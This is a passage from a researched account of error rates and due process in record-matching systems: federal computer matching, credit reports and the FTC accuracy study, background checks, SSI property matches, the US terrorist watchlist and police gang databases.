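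| Current and former federal employees behind on student loans | 46,860 | 100% |

In matches for undeclared income among tenants of subsidised housing in five cities, the share of hits confirmed ranged from 13% to 55%. Agencies did not know or could not supply the figure for most of their matches, and some low rates may reflect unfinished checks rather than wrong hits. Still, an official who acted on unchecked hits from the veterans' match could have been wrong about three people in four. Of the 37 agencies that took part in matching, 25 told OTA they had procedures to ensure the accuracy of the files. The survey also found that agencies audited only about 13% of their record systems for quality, so many had little basis for that assurance.

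Kusserow's favourite example of savings was a match of Social Security payments against Medicare's death records. It had recovered $7.5 million, and he expected the total to reach about $25 million. This was a favourable case for matching because staff have little left to decide once they have confirmed that the right person is dead. With a wage or a bank balance, they still have to apply the programme's rules.

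Other matches did much better or much worse. In draft figures from the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, which promoted matching, a comparison of tax and Labor Department records cost over $1.1 million, mostly for checking hits, and identified $103,000 in overpayments. A comparison of federal personnel and Social Security records cost less than $150,000 and identified $9.1 million. The best evidence for Kusserow came from David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, who studied wage matching by welfare agencies in two New Jersey counties, one California county and New Hampshire. Benefits exceeded costs at all four sites, by 19% to 167%, not counting any fraud the matches deterred. The researchers had chosen systems that worked well, with good wage data and enough staff to follow up hits, and they warned that matching might not pay for itself elsewhere. If it worked as well nationwide,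 they expected it to save 1 or 2% of the cost of AFDC and food stamps.

Only three of the 37 agencies told OTA that they had analysed costs and benefits before matching, and four said they had done so afterwards. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1986) looked at 17 matches in nine agencies, which its staff had picked partly because there was some sign of cost or benefit figures. Even so, no agency had accounted fully for both, and the information was not enough to judge soundly whether any of the matches was worth the money. In a companion report, GAO found "not much" documented evidence behind agencies' decisions to match.

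Neither man's case was complete. Kusserow could cite matches that saved money, but he could not cite evidence that matching saved money in general. Shattuck was right about what happened when officials acted on matches before checking them. That practice caused the worst results, but Congress could ban it without banning matching.

### Rules for matching

Congress had already begun to do so. The Deficit Reduction Act of 1984 greatly expanded matching by making states check the income of applicants and recipients in AFDC, food stamps and other programmes against wage and tax data. It also required agencies to verify a match independently before reducing or ending benefits, and to let the person contest it.

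By contrast, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped its 1979 requirement for an analysis of costs and benefits before each match. It did so in 1982, after inspectors general complained that the rules were burdensome. OTA found that OMB had never disapproved a match under its 1979 guidelines, which did not make clear whether it could. The number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984.

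The U.S. Congress set firmer conditions in the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. Agencies that wanted to match federal records now had to estimate the costs and benefits of the match and sign a written agreement setting out its purpose and how they would handle the data. Each agency had to set up a *data integrity board* of senior officials to review and approve the agreements. Before an agency acted against someone, it had to verify the information independently, notify the person of what it had found and allow time for a reply, normally 30 days. These last rules addressed what had happened to Howard, and a government abandons them when it sends out debt notices without human checking. The act covered only matches that used federal records, so it did not apply when a state compared its own welfare roll with the files of local banks, as Massachusetts had done.

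States were slow to adopt the protections. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) found that by June 1990 more than half of them had introduced the 30-day notice and the verification rule in three welfare programmes. It also found that states expected both requirements to be costly and hoped Congress would amend them. Their reluctance is understandable, because a state has to keep paying ineligible people during the notice period. Previously, recipients like Howard bore the cost of a delay, because their payments stopped while they looked for proof.

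The boards had little visible effect. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programmes at 14 federal agencies, with 447 agreements, and examined 277 of them in depth. No board had cancelled an ongoing programme or refused a proposed one as a result of the new process. GAO concluded that agencies were not giving proposals "full and earnest reviews", and found no evidence that boards used the act's privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match. Clarke and Dixon (1994) report in *Computer-Matching* that agencies had not estimated costs, benefits or both in 41% of cases. Where they had, they left out items they could reasonably have counted, and did not check the estimates after the match. Gary Condit, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the subject, complained that five years after the act nobody knew when matching was cost-effective.

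Errors therefore did not stop matching, and they changed little except the paperwork when an agency decided whether to run a match. Boards of an agency's own officials had few reasons to refuse a project that promised savings, particularly when the people its mistakes would hurt were not represented. OTA noted that a presidential commission had also recommended matching to detect fraud in government contracts, but agencies had rarely done this and still concentrated on welfare recipients and federal employees.

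The errors did change what officials could do after a hit. The *Lessard* settlement and the verification rules of 1984 and 1988 returned part of the burden of proof to the agency, at least where officials obeyed them. This protected recipients, but it may also have made matching work better, since Greenberg and Wolf had found matching cost-effective under certain conditions, including careful follow-up.

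The boards' record may also understate the act's effect, because auditors who count refusals miss the matches that agencies never proposed. When GAO reviewed the act again in 2014, officials from several agencies and inspectors general said the long approval process had discouraged them from matching. But that burden does not depend on the quality of the data, so it can deter accurate matches as easily as inaccurate ones.

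## Credit reports and private background checks

While the government matched its own files, private companies ran record systems that covered far more people. The largest belong to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which hold files on about 200 million Americans. Lenders use the files to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, and insurers and phone companies use them too. Other firms sell reports on people's criminal records to employers and landlords. Congress has regulated these companies since 1970, so their history shows how much a legal right to accurate records can achieve.

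### How a credit file is put together

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described the process in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other *furnishers* voluntarily send the bureaus reports on their customers. The bureau has to work out whose file each report belongs in from details such as a name, address, date of birth or Social Security number. The file lists the person's loans and payments, debts that have gone to collection agencies, and public records such as bankruptcies. A formula turns these entries into a *credit score*, which predicts how likely the person is to miss payments. The widely used FICO score runs from 300 to 850.

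Credit bureaus cannot rely on Social Security numbers alone to match a report to the right person's file, because furnishers often leave them out, customers misremember them and clerks mistype them. The bureaus therefore accept a report with the wrong number if the other details agree closely enough. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, described errors from a matching program that compared only seven of the nine digits. Two people with similar names and numbers can end up with each other's debts in their files. The industry calls this a *mixed file*.

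Stricter matching would cause the opposite linkage error by splitting some people's histories across several files. A lender who saw only one file might miss an unpaid debt. As the FTC noted, lenders lose more by lending to someone who defaults than by turning away someone who would have repaid. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $8,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender could wrongly refuse seven good customers to avoid one bad one and still come out ahead. This gives the bureaus, whose customers are lenders, a reason to prefer a wrong debt in a file to a missing one. Congress was concerned enough about loose matching to have the FTC study the effects of requiring bureaus to match more identifying details, according to *FTC issues report to Congress on accuracy matching and more* (2004), from the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the bureaus' trade group.

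Errors also accumulate when a bureau combines many sources. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a person with data from ten furnishers, each with an error for 1% of its customers. If the errors are independent, the chance that the person's file contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, even if the bureau joins every record correctly.

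### What the law requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Courts have not read this as a guarantee of accuracy, so a person who sues generally has to show both that the report was inaccurate and that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable. Juries often decide whether the procedures were reasonable. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against TransUnion for linking a car buyer to a suspected drug trafficker with a similar name but a different date of birth. TransUnion had the buyer's date of birth but had not compared it with the suspect's.

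Most people use the act's dispute procedure instead of going to court. As the FTC explained to a Senate committee, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, and the person can then get a free copy and dispute any entry. The bureau forwards the dispute to the furnisher and normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete an entry that proves wrong or that the furnisher cannot verify. The burden of proof is therefore formally on the companies once someone complains, but a furnisher may verify a debt by checking the same records that contained the mistake. The National Consumer Law Center argued in 2009 that bureaus and furnishers handled disputes so mechanically that some errors were impossible to dispute effectively.

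### The FTC's national study

Congress ordered the FTC in 2003 to find out how accurate credit reports were. After two pilot studies, its economists obtained a random sample of people from the bureaus' databases and sorted them into 25 bands by credit score. People with low scores were less likely to reply, so the FTC sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. It sent invitations to 28,549 people, but 3,045 were undeliverable. Of the other 25,504 people, 1,001 (3.9%) took part and gave reliable information. Despite the low response rate, the participants' scores were close to the national distribution.

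Each participant went through their reports by phone with a trained associate, who explained confusing entries and picked out alleged errors that could affect a credit score. The associate then wrote dispute letters for the participant to sign and post. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. Meanwhile, analysts at the company behind the FICO score recalculated the scores from a saved copy of the original report, so that new purchases or payments would not affect the comparison.

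| Outcome | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed an entry that could affect the score | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed at least one disputed entry | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Moved to a better risk tier for a car loan | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

More than half of the people whose scores changed saw a shift of less than 20 points, and about one participant in 250 gained more than 100. A change of tier could be expensive. In May 2012, FICO's website listed interest rates for a five-year car loan ranging from about 3.7% for the best scores to 17.3% for the worst, though few people would have moved that far.

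The FTC called an error confirmed if a bureau changed the entry. This test may have counted some correct entries as errors, because some furnishers may have given way without checking, and a bureau must delete an entry if the furnisher does not answer. The test probably also missed some errors, since 165 of the 262 people who complained still had at least one disputed entry on file afterwards. When a participant disputed the same entry at all three bureaus, the bureaus disagreed on what to do about it 31% of the time.

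Many of the disputes fit the pattern of a mixed file. Participants said 413 of the 502 collection debts they disputed belonged to someone else, and the bureaus changed about half of these entries. Identity theft could explain some of them. The study could not detect cases where a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's report.

Black participants made up 13% of the sample but 23% of those whose scores changed. White participants were less likely than others to have a confirmed error that changed their score, even after the economists allowed for income and credit score. The FTC suggested that this was because non-white participants had more collection debts on file, an average of 2.6 compared with 0.7 for white participants, and so more entries that could be wrong. But wrongly attached debts would raise that average, so the higher number of debts may be partly a result of the errors.

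In a 2015 follow-up study, the FTC surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84 still believed that their report contained an error. Half of those 84 planned to give up. The FTC found only two cases in which deleted entries had reappeared, about 1% of the people whose reports the bureaus had changed.

### Why other studies gave such different rates

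In 2004 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, reported errors in 79% of the credit reports it surveyed. It counted mistakes of any kind, including ones that could not affect a score, and did not use a representative sample. People who found a mistake may also have been more likely to return the survey. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen produced a much lower figure in 1992, when it studied people who had been refused credit for the credit bureaus' trade association. Only 8% of them asked for their report, and 3% of those got the decision reversed, which implies that errors caused just 0.24% of the refusals. This assumes that everyone who did not ask for a report had an accurate one.

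The closest comparison to the FTC's work is a 2011 CDIA-funded study by the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC). PERC also asked people to review their reports and dispute errors, but only 3.1% of the reports gained any credit score points, compared with 6.6% in the FTC's study, and only 0.5% moved to a better risk tier, compared with 2.2%.

PERC chose participants to match the census rather than the distribution of credit scores, so it had too many people with high scores, who tend to have fewer errors. It also gave participants written instructions instead of an associate to help them, and many who spotted a possible error never disputed it. Turner and colleagues at PERC calculated that if these people had disputed the errors with the same success as the others, 6.4% of reports would have had a higher score, almost the FTC's figure. They concluded that the two studies agreed, whereas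 the FTC described the results as quite different. The calculation supports the FTC's method, because it suggests that about half of the score-changing errors went uncorrected when people had to pursue them alone.

Newspapers and campaigners added to the confusion by comparing rates per report with rates per person. Most people have three reports, so the same errors affect a larger share of people than of reports, as the table above shows. Even people who used the right numbers disagreed about how to interpret them. Howard Shelanski, who directed the FTC's economics bureau, called the results "eye-opening", while the trade association said in a PR Newswire release, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, that they should reassure consumers.

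No one has repeated the FTC's study on a national sample, and newer figures are harder to interpret. In 2024 the magazine Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports. Nearly half found a mistake and more than a quarter found a serious one, but volunteers may have joined because they suspected a problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has supervised the credit bureaus since 2012, received roughly three million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reporting. One person can file several, so the total is a poor measure of how many reports are wrong. In January 2025 the agency sued Experian, alleging that it had not properly investigated disputes. A month later, the agency's new leadership under President Trump halted much of its work and dropped several other lawsuits. This gave people with errors in their files more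 reason to sue the bureaus on their own, which the Supreme Court had made harder in 2021.

### Thousands of possible terrorists

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California. The dealer refused to sell to him on credit, on the mistaken grounds that his name was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The Treasury Department publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with, and TransUnion sold lenders an alert for customers who might be on it. TransUnion's software flagged people by name alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Checking dates of birth would have ruled out most namesakes.

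Hardly any car buyers are on the Treasury's list, so most of the people flagged were bound to be innocent. But the alert cost TransUnion little to produce, and a dealer lost only one sale by turning away an innocent customer but risked a heavy penalty by ignoring a true match.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act and awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that award by five votes to four, holding that people can sue in federal court only if a violation has caused them concrete harm. The court found that 1,853 members of the group met this test because TransUnion had sent their alerts to businesses, a harm that resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not claim damages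 because no outsider had read their alerts, so the court found no concrete harm.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the court's three liberals, replied that TransUnion's conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", as quoted by Bloomberg Law. In its comparison, the majority overlooked that a credit file exists to be ready when a lender asks for it. For most of the group, having a claim depended on whether a business had happened to ask for their file during the period the lawsuit covered. The decision also lowers what a bureau can expect to pay for a careless matching rule, since most of the people the rule mislabels may never count as harmed.

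### Private checks of criminal records

Background-check firms collect criminal records from courts and other sources. They have no fingerprints, so they usually have to match the records to job applicants by name and date of birth. In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), the sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared background-check reports on 101 people with official state records. They bought two reports on each person, one from a service regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act and one from an unregulated service, such as the "people search" websites mentioned in Maryland Today's *Study shows background checks dont always check out*.

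The regulated reports listed at least one charge that was not on the person's state record for 60% of participants, and the unregulated reports did so for 50%. Omissions were even more common, with each kind of report leaving out at least one charge on the state record for about nine in ten participants. Reports also left out the outcomes of cases, as official rap sheets do. In interviews, participants described how errors had kept them from jobs, housing and education.

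Lageson explains the procedure in a related report on 98 New Jersey residents. Participants gave their fingerprints to obtain their state record, then reviewed it with the researchers to check its accuracy. The state record may still have lacked charges from other states, so some charges that appeared to be false positives could have been real. The figures also describe people with at least one error, not the share of entries that were wrong, and someone with a long record has more chances of an error. They cannot show how often reports attribute a namesake's record to a person who has none.

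Reports with so many omissions poorly serve employers who want to screen out people with convictions. Employers rarely learn of an omission, though, because nothing on the report shows that a charge is missing. If an employee later commits a crime at work, the employer can at least say that it ran a check. An applicant with a false entry learns of it if the employer sends the legally required notice, but may lose the job before the screening firm corrects the error.

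### Why the system has lasted

Credit reporting has survived more than fifty years of complaints about accuracy mainly because lenders and borrowers need different things from it. A borrower needs their own file to be right on the day they apply, but a bank with 100,000 customers can make money from a score that ranks them correctly on average. If the bank charges a few thousand of them the wrong rate, its overall results barely change, and the customers it overcharges may even be profitable.

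Lenders can also reduce the effect of errors by combining reports from different bureaus. In the FTC's study, 4.1% of participants had at least one score that changed by 30 points or more, but Turner and colleagues point out that the average of the three scores moved that far for only 1.6%. Averaging also helps borrowers, except when the same wrong debt appears at all three bureaus. Economists at the Federal Reserve found in 2004 that correcting a single problem usually changed a score very little, because most people have many accounts. The largest gains went to people whose scores were low or near the boundary of a risk category, for whom a few points mattered most.

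Errors in a borrower's favour would cost lenders more, but the FTC could not measure these, since participants seldom disputed entries that helped them. Lenders have a reason to complain about such errors, and the bureaus have a reason to listen because lenders can buy reports elsewhere, whereas an unhappy borrower cannot move their file to a competitor. The system also benefits most borrowers, who can get a loan within minutes from a bank they have never dealt with. Turner and colleagues warn that because furnishers report voluntarily, strict rules might lead them to stop, which would make scores less reliable for everyone. This argument applies less to rules on how bureaus match records to people, which would not require furnishers to do anything.

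### A property database and disability benefits

Government agencies also buy personal data from commercial firms, including address histories and lists of the property people appear to own. In fiscal year 2018, the Social Security Administration began widely using one such product, Accurint for Government, from the data company LexisNexis. The agency used it to check recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for elderly and disabled people with very little money. Recipients who own land or a building other than their home can lose the benefit.

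*Mismatched and Mistaken* (Mancini, Lang and Wu, 2021), a report for the advocacy groups National Consumer Law Center and Justice in Aging, describes what happened when the database linked a recipient to someone else's property. The agency sent a letter suspending the benefit or demanding repayment, often without identifying the property. The recipient then had to convince the local office that they did not own it, which is hard to prove with documents, particularly when the property is unnamed. Some recipients lost their income while they appealed.

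The report drew on accounts from advocates whose clients had come to them with problems, so it cannot show what share of matches were wrong. A test of a different LexisNexis product gives a rough idea of the quality of such data. *Assessment of Residential History Generation Using a Public-Record Database* compared the product's address histories with addresses that participants in a health study had given. The basic service matched 68% of the records to within 100 feet, and an enhanced version matched 87%. These rates may be good enough for estimating a neighbourhood's exposure to pollution, but an agency needs better evidence before it stops someone's only income.

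LexisNexis maintained that Accurint for Government was not a consumer report, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not apply. If so, the company does not have to meet the act's standard of accuracy or investigate disputes, and the agency does not have to send the notice a bank must send when it refuses a loan. Mancini and colleagues disagreed, and asked the agency to investigate each match independently before suspending a benefit and to keep paying anyone who appealed within 60 days. Congress had required similar checks in 1988 for matches between government files.

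## Terrorist watchlists and police gang databases

Terrorist watchlists and police gang databases record suspicions that nobody has to prove, whereas a lender can usually establish whether a debt in a credit file exists. Officials can add people who have not been convicted of a crime, usually without telling them, and other officials then treat those people differently at airports, borders and traffic stops. In 2025 the US government used gang labels as grounds for sending people to a prison in El Salvador.

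### What an error means in a list of suspects

A reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong, so a wrong suspicion does not by itself make a record faulty. An officer can stop the wrong person because their name resembles one on the list. An entry can be out of date, for example when an agency closes an investigation but leaves the suspect listed. An official can add someone who never met the list's criteria. Or an entry can be accurate and meet the criteria but still describe someone harmless, because the criteria are poor signs of danger. A teenager who wears a certain colour and is often seen with a cousin in a gang may fit a police definition of a gang member without being one.

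Auditors can detect mistaken identity, stale entries and unmet criteria by comparing records with case files. They cannot easily test the criteria, because they would have to know what the people on the list would have done if they had not been listed. The number of false positives therefore depends on which property is being tested. A border guard who stops the person named in a record has made a correct match, even if that person would never have hurt anyone.

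### How a name gets onto the US terrorist watchlist, and off it

Before 2003, US agencies kept at least a dozen terrorist watchlists. In September 2003, the president directed the government to merge them. The FBI has since run the combined list from the Terrorist Screening Center, which it renamed the Threat Screening Center in March 2025. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, describes how names enter and leave the list.

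An intelligence or law-enforcement agency first nominates a person for the watchlist, and the nomination must meet a standard of *reasonable suspicion*. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a later report on how local police use the list, the agency needs specific information that, taken as a whole, makes it reasonable to suspect the person of engaging in terrorism, preparing or aiding it, or intending to do so. A hunch is not enough, but the standard is lower than the probable cause police need for an arrest.

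The National Counterterrorism Center reviews nominations for international terrorism and the FBI reviews those for domestic terrorism. Analysts at the screening centre then make the final decision. If they accept a nomination, they export the record, which means sending it to the systems that visa officers, border guards, airport staff or police consult. The consequences depend on the part of the list:

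| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible effects on US citizens and residents |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also pose a threat of violence, such as an attack on an aircraft | Cannot fly to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Other suspects, some chosen by secret criteria | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
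| Exceptions | Associates of suspects who do not meet the standard themselves | Loss of some travel benefits, closer immigration checks |

Removal follows a similar route. If the FBI closes an investigation after finding no link to terrorism, it is supposed to ask the centre to take the person off the list. An agent has little to gain from sending that request and might face blame if the person later attacked someone.

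### What the auditors found

The Justice Department's inspector general first audited the centre in 2005 and found that its database was missing some names it should have included and had inaccurate details about others. Government Executive's *Terrorist Screening Center plagued by deficiencies, audit finds* (2005) reported that most of the call centre's staff were on loan from other agencies for at most 90 days, and that poor training and oversight left it open to data-entry mistakes. The centre's director, Donna Bucella, defended its "significant strides", according to Route Fifty's *Justice IG, FBI spar over IT management of terrorist watch list* (2005).

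The most detailed test is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007). The auditors examined 105 records that had already passed the centre's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. In 35 records, identifying details differed from those in another agency's database. Five records contained the wrong instructions for officers handling the person, and seven were missing from at least one screening system that should have included them.

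When two databases disagree about someone's details, at least one is probably wrong, but the suspicion may still be sound, so these faults do not mean that 38% of the people were innocent. The centre's own review of the No Fly List was a better test of whether people met the criteria. It cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. Staff moved 22,412 records to the Selectee List and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither. The auditors then checked 15 of the reviewed records and found virtually no errors, so the centre was able to check records carefully, but it had not applied the same care to the rest of the watchlist.

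The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General identified 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that front-line officers could not see. Another 6,262 records shared their main identifying details with at least one other record. One person had two entries, only one of which warned that the person was armed, dangerous and wanted on a warrant. The watchlist database grew from 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 in April 2007, and staff were finding problems faster than the agencies that supplied the records could resolve them.

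In 2009 the inspector general examined the FBI's own nominations. Of 68,669 identities, about 24,000 (35%) were linked to cases with outdated terrorism classifications or with classifications unrelated to terrorism. In 15% of the 216 terrorism investigations the auditors reviewed, agents had failed to nominate a suspect they should have. Agents had left the suspect on the list in 8% of closed cases and removed the suspect late in 72%.

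The FBI was therefore listing people it no longer had grounds to suspect and omitting people it did suspect. The omissions made the list less effective, and the auditors treated them as serious. But adding other people to the list does not correct an omission, and each extra record adds to the work of keeping the others accurate.

### Secure Flight and people with the same name

Between December 2003 and May 2007, officers contacted the centre about more than 99,000 possible matches. In 43.4% of these calls, staff concluded that the person was not the one on the list, and in another 3.2% they could not tell. In the other 53.4%, they concluded that the person was on the list, but not necessarily a terrorist.

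Airlines were then checking passengers against the government's lists themselves, often by name alone, as TransUnion did when it checked car buyers for its customers. Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled one on a list. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the matching in 2009 and 2010 under a programme called Secure Flight, which required passengers to give their full name, date of birth and gender.

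Checking dates of birth as well as names rules out most false matches. If birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years, a passenger with a suspect's name has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of also sharing the suspect's date of birth. The benefit is smaller when the suspect's record has a wrong or missing date, or when the software allows near matches to catch people who alter their details. GAO reported in 2014 that the TSA lacked timely and reliable information on all known matching errors, so the exact drop in errors is unknown.

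More recent complaints suggest that confusion over names has become a small part of the problem. From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to the government's redress programme for travellers. GAO found that only 289 of these came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it, and 21 were cases of mistaken identity. These figures exclude people who never complained. Secure Flight could not help someone whom an agency had listed by mistake, because better matching would identify that person more reliably.

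### Trying to get off the list

Someone who has trouble travelling can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If the case involves the watchlist, the screening centre reviews the record with the agency that nominated the person. In its reply, the government normally neither confirms nor denies that the person was listed, because it fears that a real suspect would change behaviour or destroy evidence. Applicants therefore have to contest a listing without knowing whether it exists or what they are accused of.

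Of the 289 people in GAO's figures, 268 were on the list, and the government removed 88 of them, about a third. It moved nine others to a less restrictive part of the list. In the 2007 audit, 45% of the watchlist records behind complaints needed changing or deleting. These rates can't be applied to the whole list, because people with weak cases against them have more reason to complain, and circumstances can change after a justified listing. But they show that many entries needed changing or removing when they were reviewed, and most entries are reviewed again only if somebody asks.

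A single mistake could have serious consequences, as it did for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form that asked him to tick the lists on which she should *not* appear. He instead ticked the lists on which she should, which put her on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, although she was using a wheelchair, and held her for about two hours. She flew home the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa.

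Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government invoked state secrets and fought the case for eight years, though it eventually conceded that she posed no threat. The agent learned of his mistake, on a form that a colleague could have checked in minutes, only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In 2014, after a trial, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records, warning that false information could spread through linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". Ibrahim still had no visa after the ruling. Her lawyers, who had taken the case without charging her, asked for more than $3.5 million in fees.

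Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List sued the government in *Latif v. Holder*. In 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress procedure violated due process because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their listing. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list. It also changed the procedure so that citizens and permanent residents who could not board could learn whether they were on the list and, where possible, why. A federal appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019. GAO counted only nine requests for reasons in almost two years. One had led to a downgrade, and eight were still open.

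The *Latif* litigation also raised doubts about the criteria. Government lawyers described No Fly decisions as predictive judgements about what a person might do. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer who testified for the plaintiffs, replied that the government had not tested its predictions and did not know their error rate. The courts did not require the government to measure that rate. A prediction that keeps someone off aircraft is especially hard to test, because the government can credit the ban when no attack follows.

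People who can still fly have had less success in court. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 US citizens complained of long border searches and other treatment that they attributed to the watchlist. Anas Elhady said that officers once held him in a cold cell for hours, until he needed hospital treatment. A judge ruled in 2019 that the redress process was inadequate, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, holding that such delays and intrusions did not deprive the plaintiffs of a right that would entitle them to more procedure. During the case, the government disclosed that it had given more than 1,400 private organisations access to watchlist information.

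Yonas Fikre, an American from Oregon, alleged in a lawsuit that FBI agents used the No Fly List to pressure him. He said they told him in Sudan that he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. The government took him off the list in 2016, during the case, and argued that this ended the dispute. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same conduct. The court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. If Fikre's account is true, the listing gave the FBI leverage over him whether or not it was justified, because the FBI also controlled his removal.

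### A million people and a wider definition of terrorist

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025. It counted more than one million people on the list, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. More than 99% of them were foreigners. Most of these foreigners could not use the procedure that followed *Latif* and would struggle to bring a case like Ibrahim's. The best-known lawsuits and GAO's redress figures mostly concern the small minority with the strongest rights.

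The board recommended several ways to improve the list's integrity, but it soon lost most of its members. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the Trump administration dismissed all three Democrats within about a month of taking office, which left the board without a quorum. In March 2025, GAO also made 24 recommendations to the agencies responsible for the watchlist, including time limits for dealing with complaints, and the agencies had carried out one of them by August.

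Meanwhile the government was widening the definition of a terrorist. In February 2025 it began to designate Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, a label once reserved for groups using violence for political ends (Verza, 2026, *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*). By November 2026 the number of designated groups had reached 22 (KRGV, 2026). The screening centre already had a separate watchlist for organised crime, which it had begun developing in 2015. The new policy allowed it to put members of the designated cartels and gangs on the terrorist watchlist too.

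By August 2025 the National Counterterrorism Center had created over 35,000 identity records linked to the ten groups then designated. In *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs*, a 2025 press release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence credited this work with keeping more than 6,525 "terrorists" out of the country. It gave no estimate of how many the agencies had identified correctly. In an email quoted in The Financial Express' *FBI looks to add drug cartel suspects to terror watch list*, the FBI also told agencies to share information about gang members' relatives and associates, from which the screening centre would choose names.

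The new category makes the list's statistics hard to compare over time. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reported that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, 16 times as many as before, and attributed the increase to the cartel designations. A correct match to a cartel member's record counts towards that total just as a match to an al-Qaeda suspect's does, so the rise is not evidence that more people were trying to enter the country to carry out attacks.

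### Gang databases in California, Chicago and London

Police had been listing suspected gang members for decades before the government called some of them terrorists. California's shared database, CalGang, listed more than 150,000 people when the California State Auditor examined it in 2016. Police could generally add someone who met two of several criteria, such as having gang tattoos, wearing gang clothing or associating with known members.

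The auditor reviewed the records of 100 people at four agencies and found that 13 should not have been in the database, because the agencies lacked adequate evidence for listing them. Officers had recorded 563 criteria for these 100 people, of which 131 (23%) lacked support. The second figure is higher because someone can have one unsupported entry and still meet two other criteria. The sample was too small to give a precise statewide rate, and the review could not show how many people with properly documented tattoos and friendships were in gangs.

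A search of the whole database found 42 people who were apparently less than a year old when police added them. Police had added 28 of them partly because they had "admitted" being gang members. Most were presumably older people with mistyped dates. More than 600 entries had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, and many would have remained for over a century.

California moved control of CalGang to its Justice Department in 2017 and tightened the rules. In 2020, after allegations that Los Angeles officers had falsified gang information, the city's police stopped using the database. The state attorney general then barred other agencies from using the Los Angeles records, which made up about a quarter of the database. Bad data made part of the system unusable, but only after investigators examined how officers had created it.

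Chicago's police stored gang labels in many forms and systems rather than in a single database. In 2019 the city's inspector general reported that the arrest cards on which officers had recorded gang membership since 1997 covered 134,242 people, 95% of them Black or Latino. Officers did not have to tell people about the label, and people could not appeal against it. Some officers had typed insults such as "scum bag" in the field for a person's occupation. The report did not establish how many labels were false, since the police often had too little evidence on file for anyone to check.

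More than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, had searched the Chicago police's gang information. In 2017 immigration agents raided the home of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom the police had listed as a member of two rival gangs. He spent about ten months in detention, and the city acknowledged during his lawsuit that it could not support the label. The police later planned a replacement database with more safeguards, but dropped it in 2023 after years of opposition, and a civilian oversight commission voted to prohibit it.

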